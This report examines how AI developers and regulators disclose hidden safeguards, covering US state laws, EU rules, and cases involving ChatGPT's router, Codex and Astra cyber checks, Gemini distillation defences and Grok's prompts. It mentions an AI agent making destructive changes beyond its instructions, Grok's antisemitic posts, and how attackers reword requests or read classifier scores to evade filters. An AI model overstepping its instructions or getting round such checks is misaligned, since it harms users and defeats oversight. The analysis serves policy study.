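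SB 53 requires no outside audit either. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the higher tier. Employees may be the stronger check, because they may know what a redaction conceals and the law protects those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

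New York came close to a stricter system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the version of the RAISE Act that the state enacted in December 2025. It would have required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a summary of the auditor's findings.

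The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this with rules much like California's, including nearly identical wording on redaction and misleading statements. The final law dropped the audits and has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that a new state office can write further rules. Those rules could fill some of the gaps.

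### What the European Union requires

The EU relies more on a regulator that reads the full documents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories send a detailed report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They also publish a summary of the results and safeguards where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but they may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

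EU officials can question a company about a safeguard that the public knows only in outline. California's law does not provide for this. The public still can't tell whether the company withheld details to stop attackers or to protect its business.

Companies that build products on someone else's model get a little more information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code's signatories must give these companies the necessary documentation within 14 days, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. Under the AI Act, this documentation should help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A hidden safeguard that weakens certain answers is arguably a limitation, so a software company could make a good case for being told that it exists. The company's users have no such claim under this rule.

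The EU rule that comes closest to requiring notice for each user is Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms. It applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If a hosting service removes a user's post, makes it harder to find, or suspends the user's account because content is illegal or breaks the service's rules, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to explain the facts, the rule, any use of automated tools and how to object. Social media companies therefore can't lawfully "shadowban" users in the EU, that is, hide their posts without telling them. Some researchers accused Anthropic of doing something similar to them with Fable 5.

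Whether Article 17 applies to a chatbot depends on what the chatbot does. An app that saves users' conversations, or lets them share conversations with others, is arguably a hosting service for that material. An API that processes a request and returns an answer looks much less like one. Article 17 also may not cover weakened answers, because it covers restrictions imposed over information that the user provided, and a developer who weakens an answer changes the model's reply and leaves the user's question alone.

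A lawyer could argue that a fallback suspends part of the service because of what the user wrote, and Article 17 covers partial suspensions. This argument is plausible when a user loses access to a model for days after a forbidden request, but it seems strained when a user gets a single poor answer. Article 17 may therefore give banned users in the EU a right to know why they were banned, but it probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to tell a programmer that Fable 5's help was being limited.

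### What confidential review can and can't repair

An independent reviewer could have examined Fable 5's original safeguard before the launch without publishing anything useful to an attacker. With full access to the safeguard's design, Anthropic's emails about it and a sample of flagged requests, the reviewer could have checked the estimate that it would affect 0.03% of traffic and counted how many of the flagged requests came from people who weren't building a frontier model. The reviewer could also have reported whether the emails showed that Anthropic mainly wanted to slow down its rivals. A finding that they didn't would have given Dean Ball and other critics less reason to suspect that motive.

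The reviewer could also have named the benchmarks that the safeguard would distort. That would have helped people running standard tests, but not a scientist running a new experiment that the reviewer couldn't have known about.

Review would have helped Jonathon Ready, the travel-app developer, even less. He would have had better grounds to believe the safeguard rarely made mistakes, but he still couldn't have told whether it had made one with him. Only a notice to the affected person, rather than a general assurance, helps a programmer decide what to do about a particular bad answer.

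Developers don't have to tell users immediately when a safeguard has weakened an answer. If they identified the affected answers once a week, an honest programmer would lose at most a week to bad advice, while an attacker who rewords his request after every refusal would get only one round of feedback a week. He could still send hundreds of variations at once and learn the results together, so the delay would work best with a limit on attempts.

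## What other developers announce and what they keep back

Nine months before Anthropic released Fable 5, OpenAI was switching some ChatGPT users to another model without showing them a notice. In February 2026 it did the same to programmers whose work looked like hacking. OpenAI had announced both safeguards, but some users learned of them only when the answers felt different.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

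On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan for ChatGPT to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to his death.

Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model many liked for its warmth, noticed that some answers seemed to come from a different model. The Decoder reports that users identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router chose a model for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would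 name the active model if the user asked.

Turley's rule was broader than the one OpenAI had announced. The September post had presented the router as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but many emotional conversations don't involve acute distress. Even a subscriber who had read the announcement could have been surprised when ChatGPT changed models during a chat about a breakup.

Asking ChatGPT which model is active is a poor substitute for a notice, because people have to suspect a switch before they ask. The router also handles each message separately, so it may send the question to the default model even if the safety model wrote the previous answer. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that subscribers had no way to turn the router off, and quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

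Anthropic's argument about probing hardly applies here, since few people in distress are trying to find out what triggers the router. A better reason for silence is that a message about the user's emotional state could embarrass them and end the conversation. But a small label with the model's name would avoid that problem.

Some subscribers accused OpenAI of giving them inferior models. Reasoning models usually cost more to run, so saving money is an unlikely motive for routing users to them. Either concern for users or concern about the lawsuit would have led OpenAI to build a router like this, so its existence doesn't show which mattered more.

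In October, *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still described the router as a response to signs of acute distress. OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. A model that handles these conversations well needs a router less. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the subscribers who had complained could no longer choose it at all.

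### Suspected hacking in Codex

OpenAI warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that its new monitors might affect developers who did security work. Some of them were still surprised when OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. On 12 February 2026, one subscriber noticed that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging, found that GPT-5.2 had written an answer, and asked in *Ask HN* (2026) whether others were seeing the same thing.

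The subscriber later reported that the rerouting had returned despite an identity check, which OpenAI offered as a way to regain access. At the time, OpenAI was applying the safeguard to whole accounts, but it planned to judge individual requests in most cases later. A programmer who didn't know that OpenAI had flagged their account had no reason to look for the identity check.

The missing notices also encouraged other suspicions. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained that false cybersecurity alarms were locking people out, and suspected that OpenAI was also testing different models on its customers.

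OpenAI treated the missing notices as unfinished work, whereas Anthropic had decided not to show any for Fable 5's original safeguard on AI development. Programmers who received no notice were equally uninformed in both cases, but OpenAI could add notices without abandoning its policy, while Anthropic had to reverse its policy to add them.

By June OpenAI was handling GPT-5.6 differently. When a request needed additional checks, Codex displayed a message and could offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model. OpenAI promised that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control". The two models from the February dispute are no longer available in Codex to people with ChatGPT subscriptions, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

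In June, OpenAI's help page listed two triggers for the checks: the content of the current request or answer, and a high volume of recent requests that looked risky. In the second case, checks could run temporarily on every request from the account. By July, OpenAI had removed this explanation from the page.

The old page would have helped an attacker a little, since it implied that a quiet period would end the account-level checks. It also helped honest programmers, who could have learned from it that last week's security questions might be why a request for a billing page took unusually long. OpenAI gave no reason on the page for the change, and may have wanted a shorter article.

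### Blocked requests to GPT-6 Astra

Two days before it began releasing Astra, OpenAI warned users to expect false positives. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected the checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

When OpenAI blocks a request over the API, the customer may get an error with the code "cyber_policy", which identifies only the topic. As with GPT-5, a customer can also temporarily lose access to the model after too much suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business labels each of its users with an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the suspected user; otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access.

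Astra has a second monitor for when the model exceeds its instructions, for example by making destructive changes the user didn't request. If this monitor pauses a task, users of some products can read an explanation, review what Astra did and decide whether to continue. OpenAI therefore tells users more when the suspected problem is the model's behavior rather than their own. This makes sense because an agent that deletes files usually harms its user, while someone asking for an exploit may be an attacker who would learn from an explanation.

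Even this monitor can't always give a detailed explanation, because OpenAI has promised some customers not to retain their data. A notice may therefore be vague to protect the customer's privacy rather than to keep the safeguard's workings secret.

The stricter refusal boundary for higher-risk accounts is harder to recognise. When Astra refuses, a user can't see that it would have answered the same question from another account. OpenAI lists the measures it may take against higher-risk accounts, from extra monitoring to a ban, but doesn't give the thresholds. One measure is a prompt to apply for trusted access, which gives users some hint of the reason for the refusals.

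OpenAI was more open about test results, including some unflattering ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Other figures in the card show how much help OpenAI reserves for approved defenders. In one test, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. With the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, it completed 92%. A security engineer who gets a refusal can conclude that applying for this access would probably help more than rewording the request.

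### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI restricts sexual content, romantic roleplay and several other things for ChatGPT users under 18. Because teenagers can lie about their age, it began rolling out age estimation in January 2026. OpenAI said the estimate used the person's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the person was usually active, and patterns of use over time, but it did not say how much each signal counted.

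This list doesn't help a 15-year-old much in passing as an adult. They can easily enter a false birthday, but they would struggle to make a new account look old, and few teenagers would change their sleeping hours to seem older. "Patterns of use" is so vague that it reveals almost nothing, and adults who care about privacy might reasonably want to know more about it.

An adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly classified as a teenager can find the extra restrictions in the account settings, if they know to look there. They can remove the restrictions by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

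OpenAI reports that Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests on teenage users, including self-harm and eating disorders. The scores measure how well Astra treats people once the system has classed them as teenagers, but not how often the system mistakes adults for teenagers.

### Protecting Gemini from copying

Google has said more about attempts to copy its Gemini models than about how it stops them. In February 2026, its Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation. Google said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, but it gave few details of how, so the report would be little help to a distiller trying to avoid detection.

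Google was fairly open about whom the defence protects. It said that this kind of copying mainly threatens companies that develop models or sell access to them, and usually doesn't put ordinary users at risk. Google's motive is therefore largely commercial, although a copied model might also lack the original's safeguards.

Hiding a model's reasoning from everyone is a blunter defence. OpenAI did this with its o1 model in September 2024 and said publicly that competitive advantage was one of its reasons. Google at first showed developers Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning, then replaced it with summaries in May 2025. Developers complained because they had used the raw reasoning to find out why their prompts failed. They at least knew what Google had removed, and could switch to an open model if they needed the reasoning.

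Google gives its API customers much more information about ordinary content filters. Customers can see ratings of how likely a text is to be harmful in categories such as harassment and hate speech, and can adjust the level at which Gemini blocks it. An attacker could use these ratings to see whether a new wording had moved closer to the blocking threshold, which a refusal alone wouldn't reveal. That risk is reasonable when it lets a crime novelist and a children's app use different settings, but it would be too great for a filter on biological weapons. Google doesn't let customers adjust its protections against child abuse material.

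### Grok's public prompts

xAI published the system prompts for its chatbot Grok after an embarrassing failure. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. This came three months after it had blamed an employee for the instruction about Musk and Trump. The company promised to post its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

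The offending instruction wasn't a safeguard, but developers can also put hidden safeguards in the prompt. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for both, and it adds little security risk because users often extract prompts anyway. Anthropic had been publishing the main prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, though no scandal had led it to do so.

xAI's new policy had its first serious test in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Readers of the public prompt found a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and they could see when xAI deleted it. But xAI later blamed a change to other code, which it said had fed Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours. If that is right, the public file helped people find a suspicious line and also drew attention away from the main cause. Readers had no way to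 check, because a file on GitHub doesn't prove what instructions the company's servers are using.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish much longer documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from the model itself, unlike the classifier rules that are also called a constitution.

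Both companies acknowledge having guidance that they don't publish in these documents. OpenAI says the public Model Spec may leave out details but is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends. Anthropic says it also gives Claude more specific guidelines, and that the constitution takes precedence if they conflict. Anthropic exempts some specialised models from the constitution.

Requiring unpublished rules to be consistent with the Model Spec is a weak guarantee on subjects the Spec doesn't cover. An unpublished rule that made a model vague about one of these subjects could still be consistent with the Spec, so users depend heavily on the general rules about honesty.

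The two documents are similar on refusals. OpenAI wants its models to make clear when they are not helping with all or part of a request, though they needn't give the specific reason. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. A business that builds a product on Claude can limit what Claude does but can't tell it to hide those limits from users.

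Anthropic allows Claude to openly decline part of a task but forbids it to give a weakened answer while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic calls a form of dishonesty. Less than five months after publishing this rule, Anthropic released Fable 5 with its original hidden safeguard.

Anthropic could reply that the constitution governs what Claude chooses to do, and that Claude doesn't choose to have its internal activity steered. This reading is coherent, but it makes the rule much less useful, because the user still gets a worse answer that looks like the model's best work. Anthropic's reasons for calling this dishonest apply at least as strongly when the company causes it.

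OpenAI's rules have a similar gap. In his statement about the ChatGPT router, Turley wrote that the goal was always to give answers aligned with the Model Spec. An answer could meet that standard and still come from a model the subscriber hadn't chosen. To close the gap, a developer would have to promise to be open about the whole product, including its routers, classifiers and added instructions.

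### What disclosure reveals about motives

These cases give little support for treating secrecy as a sign that a company is protecting its business. OpenAI had an obvious safety reason for the ChatGPT router but showed users no notice. It hid o1's reasoning partly for commercial reasons, and said so. xAI published its prompts largely to repair its reputation, but the public still benefited. A developer's stated reasons and internal documents are better evidence of its motives than whether it shows a notice.

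The developers found it easy to disclose that a safeguard existed, but they differed widely on the other four parts.

| Safeguard | Existence | Rule | Construction | Notice when it acts | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's router, 2025 | Announced weeks before the complaints | First "acute distress", then any sensitive or emotional topic | Chooses a model for each message | None, but ChatGPT names the model if asked | Figures for the retrained default model |
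| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | Announced | Suspected cyber misuse | Classifiers and a fallback to GPT-5.2 | At first only in one test version; logs name the model | "Very small portion" of traffic affected |
| Astra's cyber safeguards | Announced | Outlined with examples | Outlined, with details withheld | Refusal, missing content or error code | Detailed scores, including outside tests |
| ChatGPT's age estimate | Announced | Extra limits for under-18s | Types of signal, but not their weights | Status in account settings | Scores for the treatment of teenagers |
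| Gemini's distillation defences | Announced | No extraction of the model's reasoning | Mostly withheld | Unclear | One campaign that Google says it countered |
| Grok's system prompt | Published after a scandal | Published text | Published text | None needed for a standing prompt | None published with the prompt |
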